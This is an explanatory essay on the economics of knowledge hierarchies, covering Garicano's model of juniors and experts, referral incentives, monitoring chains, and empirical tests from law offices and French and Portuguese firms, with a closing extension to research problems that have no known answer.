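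Both organisations leave about three problems unsolved every ten hours. This number does not depend on P, because the expert at the top always receives as many problems as she has time for and always passes on the same fraction. The large organisation's extra layers let it solve much rarer problems, but it also meets more problems. Those left unsolved would keep another expert busy for only 9% of the day, which is too little to justify employing one.

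It would take about 11 such organisations to keep that expert busy. This gives both a reason to send their rarest problems outside, to a consultant or a specialist hospital that serves many clients. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg model the later layers of an economy's hierarchy as markets in which people sell the problems they can't solve to someone who knows more. A small organisation buys such help for problems that a large one solves in-house, so 11 juniors with access to a good outside market can do almost as well as 11 juniors inside a large firm.

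Outside help becomes more important as problems become less predictable. When every problem is an exception, hs equals 1 and the unsolved share is about 1/P. An organisation with ten juniors would have three experts in the first layer and roughly one in the second, and would still send about a tenth of its problems, or one an hour, to outside help. That is more than three times as many as either organisation in the original example.

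## Differences in ability and referrals that cannot be checked

The basic model assumes everyone is equally able and refers the right problems. On a real ward, some residents are much better than others, and the physician sees only the cases residents bring to her.

### Who should work with whom

*Inequality and the Organization of Knowledge*, by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, assumes that people have different amounts of knowledge, which they cannot change by studying. In the simplest version, problem difficulty is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A person with skill z can solve every problem up to difficulty z, so z is the share of problems she can solve alone. If juniors have skill z, the number of juniors per expert, n, is 1 / [h × (1 − z)], so an expert can support twice as many juniors if they solve 90% of their problems as if they solve 80%. An organisation short of experts, in AI safety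 or elsewhere, therefore has a reason to hire juniors selectively.

Assigning the best expert to the weakest juniors can reduce the number of problems solved, even though those juniors need the most help. Suppose one expert can solve every problem and another can solve 90%. One group of juniors has eight people who each solve 50% of problems alone, and the other has twenty who each solve 80%. Each group makes four calls an hour, so either expert could support either group. The weaker juniors' calls include many fairly easy problems, so the 90% expert can answer four-fifths of them. She can answer only half of the stronger juniors' calls, because they have already solved the easiest 80% of problems themselves. The two teams together solve 27.2 problems an hour if the better expert supports the stronger group, and 26 if the better expert supports the weaker group.

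The same reasoning applies to any two experts and any two groups, so the best juniors should work with the best experts. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite evidence of such sorting from US law firms. Older economic theories of management could not explain this sorting. In Robert Lucas's 1978 model, all workers are identical. In Sherwin Rosen's 1982 model, a manager cares only about her workers' total skill, so she would be equally happy with a few good workers or many poor ones.

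### Why people of middling skill may work alone

Experts in this model employ their juniors and keep whatever the team produces after paying them. Suppose a junior becomes slightly more skilled, by an amount ε. On her own, she would produce ε more. In a team, her expert would have solved those extra problems anyway, so the junior's improvement only saves some of the expert's time. If the expert has skill m and pays the junior w, the time saved is worth

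ε × (m − w) / (1 − z).

This is less than ε, because m is at most 1 and a junior will join a team only if it pays her at least the z she could earn alone. An expert who improves by ε raises the output of all n of her juniors, which is worth n × ε to her. Extra skill is therefore worth least to juniors, more to people who work alone, and most to experts.

The table shows the result when calls take 48 minutes and all skill levels are equally common in the population. The earnings of someone working alone equal the share of problems she can solve.

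| Share of problems solved alone | Role | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Junior | 0.13 |
| 30% | Junior | 0.33 |
| 62% | Works alone | 0.62 |
| 90% | Expert | 1.02 |
| 100% | Expert | 1.25 |

The least skilled 58% of people become juniors and the most skilled 33% become experts. The 9% in between work alone because they gain nothing from joining a team. As juniors they would bring experts only hard problems, and as experts they would fail on many calls. This group exists only because expert time is so scarce in this example. If calls took less than 45 minutes, everyone would join a team.

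### How cheaper communication changes pay

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also worked through an example in which harder problems are rarer, and cut the length of a call from 48 minutes to 12. The ratio of the best-paid junior's earnings to the worst-paid junior's fell from 3.13 to 1.23, while the same ratio among experts rose from 1.25 to 5.04. The gap between the highest and lowest pay in the whole economy hardly changed, from 6.25 to 6.3.

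When calls are long, even the best expert can support only a few juniors. A junior who is slightly worse than those few has to work with a worse expert, so small differences in skill lead to large differences in pay. When calls are short, juniors with quite different skills work with experts who are nearly equally good, so a better junior gets only slightly better help. The best experts gain from shorter calls because they can apply their knowledge to larger teams.

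Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg call this effect on the better juniors "the shadow of superstars". They argue that it helps explain American wages after the mid-1980s, when top earners pulled away from the middle while the lowest earners caught up slightly. They accept that the evidence is only indirect. Computers that took over routine work from middle earners could have produced a similar pattern.

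In *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006) also let people choose how much to learn, assumed that able people learn more easily, and allowed any number of layers. The best juniors still work with the best experts, but organisation widens the differences in knowledge that people start with. Less able people learn less than they would alone because they can ask for help, while the most able learn more because they can apply their knowledge across a large team. Easier communication strengthens both effects. Easier learning leads everyone to learn more and widens the pay gaps among juniors and among experts.

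### Asking too often and asking too seldom

So far we have assumed that juniors ask for help exactly when they need it. In the earlier example, a physician supports twenty residents, who solve 80% of their problems and keep her fully occupied with four fifteen-minute calls an hour. If the residents also ask about one in ten of the problems they could have solved, they refer 28% of problems instead of 20%, and she can support only fourteen residents.

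If the residents instead keep back one in ten of the problems they can't solve, the physician gets 3.6 calls an hour, and about every two and a half hours a patient misses advice that would probably have helped. When she is fully booked, a needless call takes the place of a necessary one, so either mistake can leave a patient untreated. She will notice if residents ask too often, because she can't keep up, but if they ask too seldom, she notices only that she has six free minutes an hour.

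Needless calls lengthen waits much more when the expert is already busy. Suppose the physician has sixteen residents, so calls take up 80% of her time. If calls arrive at random, a resident waits thirty minutes on average before the physician is free. If the residents also begin asking about one in twenty of the problems they could have solved, calls take up 96% of her time and the average wait rises to three hours.

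Delay also adds up as a problem moves through the layers. *Queues and Hierarchies* (2001) studies organisations whose workers differ in the range of tasks they can perform. A hierarchy can save money by letting unskilled workers handle most tasks, but tasks that pass through several layers may take longer. For example, if physicians and specialists are each busy 80% of the time, a problem that only a specialist can solve takes about an hour and a half: two half-hour waits and two fifteen-minute calls. A resident could solve a common problem without waiting. If delay matters a lot for the rare problems, the hospital may do better with fewer layers, or with experts who have more spare time than the basic model allows.

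### Why juniors keep cases they should pass on

A junior may also have a financial reason to refer the wrong problems. *Referrals*, by Garicano and Santos, studies professionals who hand over a whole case instead of asking a question about it. The person who first examines the case learns its value, which nobody else can verify.

Suppose a junior lawyer could earn $5,000 from a small case and $20,000 from a large one, while a trial specialist could earn $6,000 from the small case and $100,000 from the large one. The specialist has other work, so small cases aren't worth her time. To get the large one, she must pay the junior at least $20,000. But if she offers that price for any case, the junior will refer small cases too and claim that they are large. A fixed price works well when specialists refer small cases to juniors, because specialists want to keep the large ones anyway.

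The specialist could instead pay the junior a third of what the case brings in. The junior would then keep small cases and pass on large ones. But the specialist would receive only two-thirds of what her work earns, so she would have less reason to work hard. She could neglect a good case and say that it had been weak. Garicano and Santos show that in a market where people make such deals case by case, this problem gets worse as cases become more valuable, until juniors keep the cases they most need to pass on.

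A partnership can do better because its members agree in advance how to divide cases and income, including the income from cases that juniors keep. Juniors then gain less by keeping a large case. In the model, partnerships always lead to the right referrals when the large cases are valuable enough. But sharing income may weaken everyone's reason to work hard, even on cases that nobody refers.

Another arrangement is a retainer, where the junior pays the specialist in advance for the right to hand over any case at a fixed price. The specialist keeps all the income from the cases, so she works hard, but she also gets small cases that waste her time. In one of Garicano and Santos's numerical examples, a retainer is best when fewer than 48% of cases are small, and a partnership is best between 48% and 93%. Above 93%, the junior should keep every case.

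The accounting group Andersen Worldwide had this difficulty for years. Its auditors often came across consulting work while examining clients' accounts. At first the firm pooled all income and divided it equally between auditors and consultants. Auditors therefore readily passed the work on, but consultants felt underpaid. In 1988 the partners separated the two businesses and agreed that the more profitable one would give 15% of its income to the other. An auditor who passed on a consulting job now gave up most of the income from it, and auditors began to keep such jobs. Ten years later the consultants asked an arbitrator to split the firm.

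Garicano and Santos also describe injury lawyers in New York who share fees with the lawyers who refer clients to them. These examples suggest that the incentives are real, but the New York data do not show whether lawyers refer too few cases.

### When neither side can check the other

When a junior asks for advice and keeps the case, the expert has to judge how hard the question is, and the junior has to judge whether the expert is likely to know the answer. Fuchs, Garicano and Rayo (2014), in *Optimal Contracting and the Organization of Knowledge*, studied what happens when neither can check. Problems that a skilled junior could not solve are harder on average, so someone selling an unsolved problem wants to seem less skilled than she is. Experts want to seem more knowledgeable than they are.

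If juniors can verify what the expert knows, they can pay her by the hour and keep the value of any solutions, so they have no reason to misstate how hard their problems are. If the expert can instead verify the juniors' skill, she can buy their unsolved problems and keep the proceeds, so she gains nothing by pretending to know more than she does. In both cases, the person with private information bears the consequences of using it badly.

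When neither side can check what the other knows, deals made after a junior gets stuck break down if some people ought to work alone. In the example with 48-minute calls, the least knowledgeable experts can solve 67% of all problems. They should work with juniors who can solve none, and pay them 0.13 for each unsolved problem. But someone who can solve 62% of problems alone could claim to know nothing and sell the rest at the same price. The expert would expect to solve 67% of these problems but would solve only 13%, because the seller would already have solved nearly all the problems the expert can solve.

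Fuchs and colleagues found that a contract signed before work begins solves this. The expert pays each junior a fixed wage, plus a bonus for every problem the junior solves alone, and keeps the rest of the output. More skilled juniors get a lower fixed wage and a higher bonus. In the example, the terms are as follows.

| Share of problems the junior solves alone | Fixed wage | Bonus per problem solved alone |
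|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| 30% | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| 58% | 0 | 1.00 |

Juniors choose the terms meant for them, because skilled juniors prefer a high bonus and unskilled ones prefer a safe wage. The person who solves 62% of problems alone no longer gains by posing as a beginner. She would receive the wage of 0.13 but give up almost half the value of every problem she solved herself, so she would earn 0.47 an hour instead of 0.62. She would not gain by posing as an expert either, because she would have to pay her juniors and would earn only 0.61 from the problems she could help them solve.

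This contract looks much like the one in a professional firm, where the most knowledgeable people own the business and pay their associates a salary and a bonus. It is the only kind of contract in the model that gets everyone into the right role when some people should work alone.

The contract depends on knowing whether the junior solved a problem alone, solved it with help or did not solve it. Fuchs and colleagues also found that if experts' pay cannot depend on whether their advice works, the market for advice collapses completely, however much people could gain from it. This could be a serious obstacle in research, where it may take years to find out whether advice worked.

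### Mistakes that juniors do not notice

In Garicano's model, a junior always knows when she can't solve a problem. The model doesn't cover a resident who confidently gives the wrong treatment. She makes no referral, so the physician never hears about the patient.

The time constraint still shows how this could mislead an organisation. Suppose residents can't solve 20% of their problems, but don't realise this for a quarter of them. They then refer only 15%, and 5% of patients get the wrong treatment without anyone knowing. If the hospital counts calls to decide how many residents a physician can support, it will conclude 27 instead of 20. With sixteen residents, the average wait for her help falls from thirty minutes to eleven. Overconfident residents would therefore look like well-trained ones, and the hospital might supervise them less.

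The physician can find these mistakes only by checking work that residents think they have finished. If each check takes five minutes, and each mistake takes the usual fifteen to correct, she can support only eight residents. If she checks a random tenth of the work, she can support 22, but she finds only a tenth of the mistakes. Checking also helps only if she can recognise a mistake.

### A hierarchy based on who can judge whose work

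A research leader may not know enough about a colleague's task to judge whether the colleague did it properly. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) models a lead scientist whose team members work on different but related tasks. The tasks lie along a line, with the leader's own at one end. Each task is to find which of two possible answers is correct, and neighbouring tasks are more likely to have the same answer. Team members learn the answer to their own task if they do the work, and otherwise their reports are uninformative.

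The leader can't look up the answers, but can pay members when their reports agree with those of someone working nearby. If two people whose tasks are a distance d apart both do the work, their reports agree with probability ½ × (1 + e^(−kd)), where k measures how quickly tasks become unrelated. A member who merely guesses will agree half the time. If doing the work costs a member g in effort, the bonus for agreement must therefore be at least 2g × e^(kd), and the leader should expect to pay

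g × (1 + e^(kd)).

This amount rises more and more steeply with distance. Suppose g is 1, k is 2, and two members work at distances of 0.5 and 1 from the leader. If the leader judges both directly, the expected payments are 3.7 and 8.4. If the leader judges the nearer member, who then judges the other, each expected payment is 3.7, and the total falls from 12.1 to 7.4. With more members, the cheapest arrangement is a chain in which each person's report helps to judge the next person.

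It might be cheaper still to let colleagues judge each other. But if two people each suspect that the other won't do the work, neither can count on a bonus for agreement, and both may stop trying. Ichihashi and colleagues look for contracts that rule this out. The leader first makes sure the nearest member has a reason to work whatever the others do, then uses that member's report to motivate the next. The leader therefore ignores some useful information, since the further member's results would also help show whether the nearer one did the work.

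People in Garicano's hierarchy rise by knowing how to solve rarer problems, but in this one they rise by doing work the leader can easily judge, so those whose tasks are least familiar to the leader are at the bottom. Leaders also have a reason to choose tasks too close to their own expertise. Giving people tasks further from it would produce more knowledge, but would make them more expensive to motivate.

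Ichihashi and colleagues suggest assigning tasks at random and in secret. Members would usually work on the widely spaced tasks that produce the most knowledge. Occasionally, two of them would get almost the same task and a large bonus if they agreed. Since nobody would know when this was happening, everyone would have a reason to work carefully.

This would discourage people from skipping the work, but it might not catch honest mistakes. In the model, anyone who makes the effort gets the right answer. In practice, two diligent researchers with the same misconception could agree and both collect the bonus.

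## Evidence from law firms, factories and offices

Economists who test these theories can seldom observe workers asking questions. They usually know how many people hold each kind of job, what those people earn and sometimes what the firm produces, and must infer from this who knows what and who asks whom. Tests were also slow to appear. In *A Test of Garicano's Knowledge Model*, Bouziri and Diaye (2014) tested two of the model's predictions using French records that match employees to employers, and remarked that few papers had attempted such tests at the microeconomic level.

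### Associates and partners in law offices

Law offices suit the theory well because their main inputs are people's time and expertise. Partners share in the firm's income, while associates are salaried lawyers who usually take the less demanding parts of a case. *Managerial Leverage Is Limited By the Extent of the Market* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2005) uses data on thousands of law offices from the 1992 US Census of Services. The data include how many partners and associates each office had and how many of its lawyers worked mainly in one of thirteen fields.

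Their main prediction is that larger local markets should have more specialists and more associates per partner. In a small town, a lawyer who handled only tax cases would often have nothing to do, so most lawyers take whatever comes in. A city has enough tax work to keep a specialist busy. She uses what she learns about tax more often than a generalist would, so learning to solve rarer tax problems is worthwhile for her. Once she can solve them, it is also worthwhile to have associates handle the ordinary ones.

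The census figures fit this. When employment in a county doubles, the share of lawyers who work in an office with at least one associate rises by 4.3 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in local industry and population. The share is about 30 points higher in very large markets than in very small ones. Almost all of this difference comes from partners having more associates each, as the share of lawyers who are partners with associates hardly changes. The share of lawyers who both specialise and work with associates, or are associates, rises by about 40 points, while the share of generalists in offices without associates falls by about 35.

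Big-city lawyers may also get harder cases, because clients elsewhere send them their most difficult problems. Garicano and Hubbard therefore repeated the analysis using only small, isolated markets, where they found no sign that the mix of clients changed with market size. The results were almost the same. They also compared offices with the same number of lawyers, since large offices may need more hierarchy wherever they are. Among offices with two to seven lawyers, those in larger markets were still more likely to have associates.

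Offices that mainly serve businesses have more associates in larger markets, but offices that mainly serve individuals do not, even though their lawyers specialise more there. Garicano and Hubbard suggest that individuals' legal problems are mostly routine, so even a small-town generalist can already solve nearly all of them and a specialist has little more to learn. This is plausible, but they had no measure of how difficult the problems were.

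The other comparison is with paralegals and secretaries. State laws prohibit them from giving clients legal advice, so a partner can't pass them harder work however much she specialises. Non-lawyers make up 58% of the people in business-oriented offices in very small markets and 62% in very large ones, while the share of lawyers who are associates rises by about 25 points over the same range. If big-city partners simply had more staff of every kind, non-lawyers per lawyer would have risen about as much as associates per partner.

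For tax reasons, the census form did not separate partners from associates in law firms organised as corporations, so the analysis covers only about two-thirds of the industry. The census also did not record which associates worked with which partners, or whether associates asked them questions.

### Why lawyers have so few juniors

Most law offices have no associates. About 19% have some but no more than one per partner, and 8% have more than one per partner. These ratios are far below those in the earlier examples, where each expert had at least three juniors even when the juniors could solve nothing.

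One reason is that a partner often takes over a hard problem instead of explaining how to solve it. Garicano and Hubbard's model assumes this. Each lawyer, including the partner, brings in one lawyer's worth of work. The associates do everything they can, and the partner does the rest. If associates can solve a share F(z) of problems, the partner's time is full when

(n + 1) × [1 − F(z)] = 1,

where n is the number of associates per partner. An office with one associate per partner is therefore one in which associates can handle half of the work. With four associates per partner, they would have to handle 80%. If associates can handle only a third, there is one associate for every two partners.

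When juniors can handle half of the work, the partner can support only one of them, while the physician who gives fifteen-minute answers can support eight. So an expert can support far more juniors by telling them what to do than by doing it for them.

### Lawyers' earnings

Garicano and Hubbard also used the census to study what lawyers earn. They found, as Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report, that partners with more associates earn more, and that associates earn more in offices where partners earn more. Lawyers who work alone earn less than partners in large firms but more than associates, except in very large cities, where some associates earn more. One would expect this pattern if the best juniors worked with the best experts and people of middling skill worked alone.

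Partners' and associates' pay rise together, but Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg acknowledge that differences in demand between offices could explain this. An office with a few rich clients could pay everyone well regardless of what they knew, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

*Earnings Inequality and Coordination Costs*, by Garicano and Hubbard, reports that earnings inequality among lawyers rose substantially between 1977 and 1992, and that the numbers of partners and associates changed in ways consistent with falling coordination costs. The paper does not measure these costs directly, so this evidence is also indirect.

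*The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies* uses the same kind of census data to estimate how much lawyers gain from working in hierarchies. It reports that lawyers' earnings and organisation generally fit the theory's main predictions. An earlier draft, *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies*, describes the effect on productivity as "substantial, but not dramatic", and explains that lawyers lose a lot of time when they work through other people.

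### What happens when a French factory adds a layer

The largest test covers French manufacturing from 2002 to 2007. *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies* (Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg, 2015) started with 553,125 firm-years (one firm observed for one year). Matching the firms' accounts to their payroll reports and cleaning the data left 451,475, which covered about 90% of the industry's value added (the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the inputs it buys).

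They sorted employees into layers by occupation. Clerks and blue-collar workers make up the bottom layer, followed by supervisors, senior staff, and finally directors and owners who draw a wage. A firm counts as having a layer if anyone in that category works there for even an hour. The average firm has two and a half layers.

The theory predicts that people in a firm's existing layers need to know more as the firm grows, but less once it adds a layer to handle the rarer problems, as in the earlier example of sixty juniors. A new manager is expensive, so the firm should add one only after it has grown a good deal. If pay reflects knowledge, pay in the existing layers should rise as the firm grows and fall when it adds a layer.

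Average wages exaggerate how much less bottom-layer employees earn in firms with more layers. Among medium-sized firms of each type, employees in one-layer firms earn an average of 27.17 euros an hour, while the bottom layer earns 18.15 euros in two-layer firms and 16.91 in three-layer firms. The one-layer average is misleading partly because a few very high values raise it. In the median one-layer firm, employees earn only 17.50 euros an hour. One-layer firms also have only about four employees on average, and in roughly one in eight of them the only layer is not clerks or blue-collar workers, so it must consist of supervisors, senior staff or owners.

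Following the same firm from one year to the next is more informative. The table shows the average change in hourly pay in each existing layer when a firm adds one layer, compared with the general trend.

| Change in the firm | Bottom layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one layer to two | −12% | | |
| From two layers to three | −5% | −23% | |
| From three layers to four | −2% | −6% | −18% |

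When firms add a layer, pay falls in every existing layer, and it falls most in the layer just below the new one. This fits the theory, since the people in that layer used to handle the rarest problems, which the new manager now takes over. Pay rises in every remaining layer when firms drop a layer, and in every layer when they grow without adding one. In three-layer firms that grow this way, for example, 10% more value added goes with about 1.5% more pay in each layer.

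The new manager earns 51% more than the firm's previous average when a firm goes from one layer to two, and more than four times that average when it goes from three to four. This offsets the fall in pay lower down, so average pay across the firm hardly changes, which may be why earlier studies missed the fall.

### Could something else explain the fall in pay?

Caliendo and colleagues found that when firms added a layer of management, pay fell in the lower part of the firm-wide pay distribution. They looked at everyone's pay regardless of title because a change of title alone can lower average pay within a layer. If a firm gives its best-paid worker the title of supervisor and changes nothing else, average pay in the old layer falls because that person has moved out of it, but the firm-wide distribution stays the same.

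Pay rises in growing firms that keep the same number of layers, which suggests that lower pay did not cause the growth. If firms had grown because cheaper labour let them expand, pay should have fallen in these firms.

Very few employees seem to take a pay cut. Firms lower average pay in a layer by promoting or dismissing its best-paid people and hiring others who earn less. The new hires have less work experience than the people they replace but about the same education. By contrast, firms that grow without adding a layer hire people who earn more than the existing average.

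Caliendo and colleagues stress that none of these results is causal, because they did not find an outside event that made some firms add layers and left others alone. A new owner, for example, might hire more managers and cheaper workers at the same time for reasons unrelated to solving problems. Researchers have found many of the same patterns in Sweden, Denmark and Portugal, so the patterns are probably not peculiar to France, but this does not show what causes them.

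### Is pay a good measure of knowledge?

The French study treats a person's wage as a measure of what she knows. Economists often do this, and nobody has a better measure for a whole industry. But people also earn more because they have been at a firm for a long time, bargain well, or work for a firm that is doing well and shares its profits. If a firm pays for seniority, replacing experienced workers with beginners will lower its wages even if the beginners know just as much about the job.

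Caliendo and colleagues tried to check the wage results against education and experience. The payroll data recorded neither, so they used a labour survey to estimate both from employees' wages, ages, occupations and industries. Because the estimates depend partly on wages, the check is not fully independent. The results for experience are more convincing than those for education, since experience depends heavily on age, which the payroll data record.

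The estimates also leave most of the change in pay unexplained in firms that grow without adding a layer. If a three-layer firm doubled its value added, pay in its bottom layer would rise by about 11% by these estimates. Those employees' average time in education would rise by only about 0.3%, and their experience would fall slightly. They may have learned useful things that neither measure captures, or the firm may have shared its gains with them.

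Pay falls when successful firms add a layer, which profit-sharing does not easily explain. In a 2012 draft, Caliendo and colleagues argued that this fall contradicts theories in which growing firms always pay more, either to discourage slacking or because workers bargain for part of the profits.

### The prediction that failed

The French data fit the theory less well on the number of juniors per expert. If a new layer lets workers know less, they should ask more questions, and each supervisor should be able to support fewer of them. But hours worked in the bottom layer rose relative to supervisors' hours, by about 19% when firms went from two layers to three and by about 7% when they went from three to four.

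In a footnote, Caliendo and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for this mismatch. Firms that add a layer may also grow in the ordinary way during the same year, which should raise the number of workers per supervisor. Hiring supervisors may take longer than hiring workers. Communication may also have become easier in these firms. They did not test these explanations. The theory therefore predicts changes in pay better than changes in the span of control, even though the span follows more directly from its assumptions.

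The occupational layers are also only a rough guide to who helps whom. In the theory, each layer is smaller than the one below, but in 37% of three-layer firms, at least one layer works more total hours than the layer below it. Some people in the higher layers probably have no juniors. For example, the supervisor category includes quality control technicians, who may test products all day instead of answering questions.

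### Does an extra layer make a firm more productive?

Portuguese data give better evidence of cause and effect. In *Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms*, Caliendo, Mion and colleagues (2019) had data on the quantities firms produced as well as their revenue. When an outside change in demand or productivity led a firm to add a layer, it produced about 6% more from the same inputs, but its revenue from those inputs fell by about 3%. Their explanation is that the new layer reduced the cost of producing more, so the firm produced more and had to lower its prices to sell it.

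Firms that become more productive for other reasons may also add layers, so "Productivity and Organization in Portuguese Firms" uses changes that firms did not bring about themselves. One test uses earlier shocks to each firm's demand and costs, and another uses the end of textile import quotas after China joined the World Trade Organization, which exposed some Portuguese firms to much stronger competition. Between 2002 and 2005, one maker of knitted pullovers saw its unit sales fall by half, let 27 people go and removed a layer of management. Its output from given inputs fell by 53%, but it raised its prices by 35%, and its revenue from given inputs rose by about 10%.

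A factory that switched to fewer but better pullovers might produce similar figures. Separating changes in productivity from changes in demand requires assumptions about how demand differs between firms, and these are relatively strong by the study's own account. The same reasoning also applies to other large investments, such as a new building, according to the study. So the results are good evidence that reorganisation affects productivity, but they don't show that the new managers helped by answering difficult questions.

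### Databases and networks

Raghuram Rajan and Julie Wulf studied about 300 large American companies and found that they became flatter between 1986 and 1998. More people reported directly to the chief executive, and there were fewer layers between the chief executive and the heads of divisions. Easier learning could have caused this, since it allows people to work with less help, but we can't tell without knowing which technologies the firms had adopted.

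Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen tried to separate the effects of different technologies by combining a survey of management practices in about 1,000 firms with data on the technology each firm used. Some firms had software that made information easier to get, for planning operations or for designing and making products. Others had networks that made it easier to communicate. The theory predicts that easier learning should move decisions down to juniors and that easier communication should move them up.

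Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that both predictions held. In firms with the planning or design software, people lower down made more of the decisions. In firms with better networks, plant managers took over decisions from workers, and head offices took over decisions from plant managers. A general trend toward delegation would not easily explain these results, because the two kinds of technology had opposite effects.

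However, the firms chose their own technology. A head office that already wanted more control over its plants might have installed a network to get it. Networks also make it easier to supervise people, which might lead a head office to take over decisions even if nobody asks it for help. Bloom and his co-authors did not claim that their results were causal.

Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg also mention a study by Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar with evidence closer to the level of individual problems. When a Colombian bank introduced software that scored loan applications, its managers spent more of their time on the hardest decisions. The theory predicts this shift when a tool helps juniors settle the easier cases.

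### Monitoring, competition and careers

About 11% of all law offices have exactly one associate, and among offices with any associates, one is the most common number. Garicano and Hubbard argue that these offices count against theories that managers have juniors because juniors need watching, or because competition for promotion makes juniors work harder. A partner with only one associate is not coordinating a team of associates, and that associate has no other associates to compete with for promotion.

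This shows that a hierarchy can exist without a team of juniors, but it is little evidence about large firms. Most associates work in offices with more than five associates, where partners may well rely on competition. And a partner might want to monitor even a single associate who was inclined to slack.

Monitoring could also explain part of the French results. Caliendo and colleagues point out that in some theories, firms can pay people less when each manager watches fewer of them, because closer supervision replaces high wages as a reason to work hard. But in firms that added a third or fourth layer, each supervisor had more workers. For those firms, the monitoring theory has the same difficulty explaining the number of workers as the knowledge theory, and it also wrongly predicts the change in their pay.

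*Testing Models of Hierarchy* compares several theories using the personnel records of one large European high-tech manufacturer from 1997 to 2004. Unlike the French data, these records show who reported to whom. Managers gained subordinates, pay differences between levels grew and the company added a level, which is broadly what Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's model predicts when communication gets easier. But the company kept moving people between jobs as it learned how good they were, and employees became more skilled as they worked. A model in which everyone's ability and knowledge are fixed from the start cannot explain this.

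Organisations may also fail to find the best arrangement. Some groups in the laboratory experiment by Klockmann and colleagues settled on an inefficient division of knowledge, even with only a few people and a simple task. If real firms make similar mistakes, the typical number of juniors per expert may not be the best, even if the theory is right about what the best number is.

### What a more direct test would need

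None of these studies of firms recorded individual questions and answers. A call centre or a hospital could in principle do so by logging how many problems each junior met, how many they referred, how long each referral took and whether the answer worked. Researchers could then measure the exception rate and the helping cost directly, without using pay as a proxy for knowledge.

A manager could then test each change separately by giving some randomly chosen teams a better reference database and others a faster way to reach an expert. The theory predicts that the first group would refer fewer problems. The second group should refer more, but only after the organisation has had time to hire or train people differently, so a test lasting a few weeks might miss the effect.

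### How much of this applies to research

None of these studies set out to examine research organisations. The French data cover manufacturing firms. Some of their employees presumably did research, but the occupational layers do not separate them from other staff. The high-tech manufacturer probably employed researchers too, but the results describe the company as a whole.

Law is the closest comparison to research. Lawyers deal with unfamiliar problems, learn much of their work through practice and often begin as associates before becoming partners. The small number of associates per partner may therefore be a better guide to research than the larger numbers in the hospital examples, especially where a senior researcher has to work through a problem herself before she can help. This is an inference from the similarity of the work, and none of these studies tested it.

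A lawyer can usually give a client useful advice even when the law is unsettled, and a factory that cannot fix a machine can buy another one. In research, however, an open problem may stop the work for years. The census forms and payroll records used in these studies do not record such problems, so they cannot show how many juniors an expert should have when many of the juniors' questions have no known answer.

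## What happens when no expert knows the answer

Garicano's basic model is about dividing known solutions among people. Open problems have no known solution, but requests for help with them still take up experts' time.

### When to stop asking

Since juniors often can't tell which problems are open, an organisation has to decide when to give up on one. In the earlier example with eighteen-minute calls, an hour of an expert's time is worth 1.02 units of output, so a call uses about 0.31 units. A solved problem is worth one unit, so calling the last person in line is worthwhile only if the chance of an answer is above 31%.

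Suppose 100 of every 1,000 problems are open, and everyone has the same training as before. Juniors solve 632 problems and refer 368. The first expert solves 244 of these and leaves 124, including the 100 open ones. A second expert could solve only 22 of the 124, or 18%, whereas without the open problems she could have solved 91% of those that reached her. An expert's hour is worth a little less when some problems are open, but asking her would still be worthwhile only if the chance of an answer were above 25%. The organisation therefore gives up on the 22 problems she could have solved, because it can't tell them apart from the open ones.

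### When the expert has to work out the answer

An expert who doesn't know an answer can sometimes find one. Garicano's model leaves this out, but it is easy to add. The following extension is a new, unpublished calculation.

Suppose every problem is an exception. The expert spends T hours finding each answer and then h hours explaining it to the junior. The number of juniors she can support is

n = 1 / (h + T).

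If explaining an answer takes fifteen minutes, an expert can support four juniors when she already knows the answers, 1.33 when each answer takes half an hour to find, and 0.8 when it takes an hour. In the last case, the organisation needs five experts for every four juniors, because an expert spends more time on each problem than the junior does.

These nine people would produce more if they all worked alone. Someone who takes an hour to find an answer and another hour to do the work completes half a problem per hour, so nine people complete 4.5. Organised as five experts and four juniors, they complete only four, because each problem still takes two hours and an expert spends another fifteen minutes explaining the answer to a junior. This arrangement would produce more only if experts found each answer more than fifteen minutes faster than juniors would.

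Shorter explanations also help little when the expert has to find the answer first. Halving the explanation time h doubles the number of juniors she can support if she already knows the answers, but raises it by only about 1% if she needs ten hours to find each one.

### Using the same answer again

The hierarchy recovers if one answer solves several juniors' problems. If an answer serves k similar problems, the expert spends only T/k hours searching per problem, and the span becomes

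n = 1 / (h + T/k).

The table shows the number of juniors per expert when explaining takes fifteen minutes.

| Time to find an answer | Used once | Used twice | Used 4 times | Used 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Half an hour | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |
| One hour | 0.80 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.86 |
| Ten hours | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.80 |

When an answer takes an hour to find, using it twice is enough to make the hierarchy better than working alone. Output per person is then 0.57 instead of 0.5. In general, the hierarchy wins if

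T × (1 − 1/k) > h,

so the search time it saves must exceed the time it spends on explanations.

Reuse also justifies the hierarchy in Garicano's original model, where an expert's study is worthwhile because many juniors use what she learns. With open problems, the expert does the work after the question arrives instead of before, but it is still worthwhile only if several juniors use the result.

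How often an answer gets used depends partly on the organisation. If ten juniors have the same problem and each asks a different expert, all ten experts may spend an hour finding the same answer. The organisation could avoid this by sending such problems to one expert or by having the experts share what they find. But someone has to recognise that the problems are similar, which may be hard before anyone has solved one.

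### Experts appear one layer at a time

An organisation can't hire experts in problems that nobody has noticed yet. *Organizing Growth* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2007) models how an economy builds up expertise in a new technology. At first, everyone works alone, learns to solve the common problems and discards the rest. In the next period, some people notice that others are discarding valuable problems, and become experts who buy and solve them. These experts discard what they can't solve, which gives a second layer of experts something to specialise in. Only one layer can form in each period.

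Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg give two reasons for the delay. People can't know in advance which problems will matter, so there were no experts in internet marketing until businesses used the internet. A specialist also needs others who can bring her the right questions. A radiologist who knows only a few kinds of tumour depends on ordinary radiologists and cancer doctors to find those cases.

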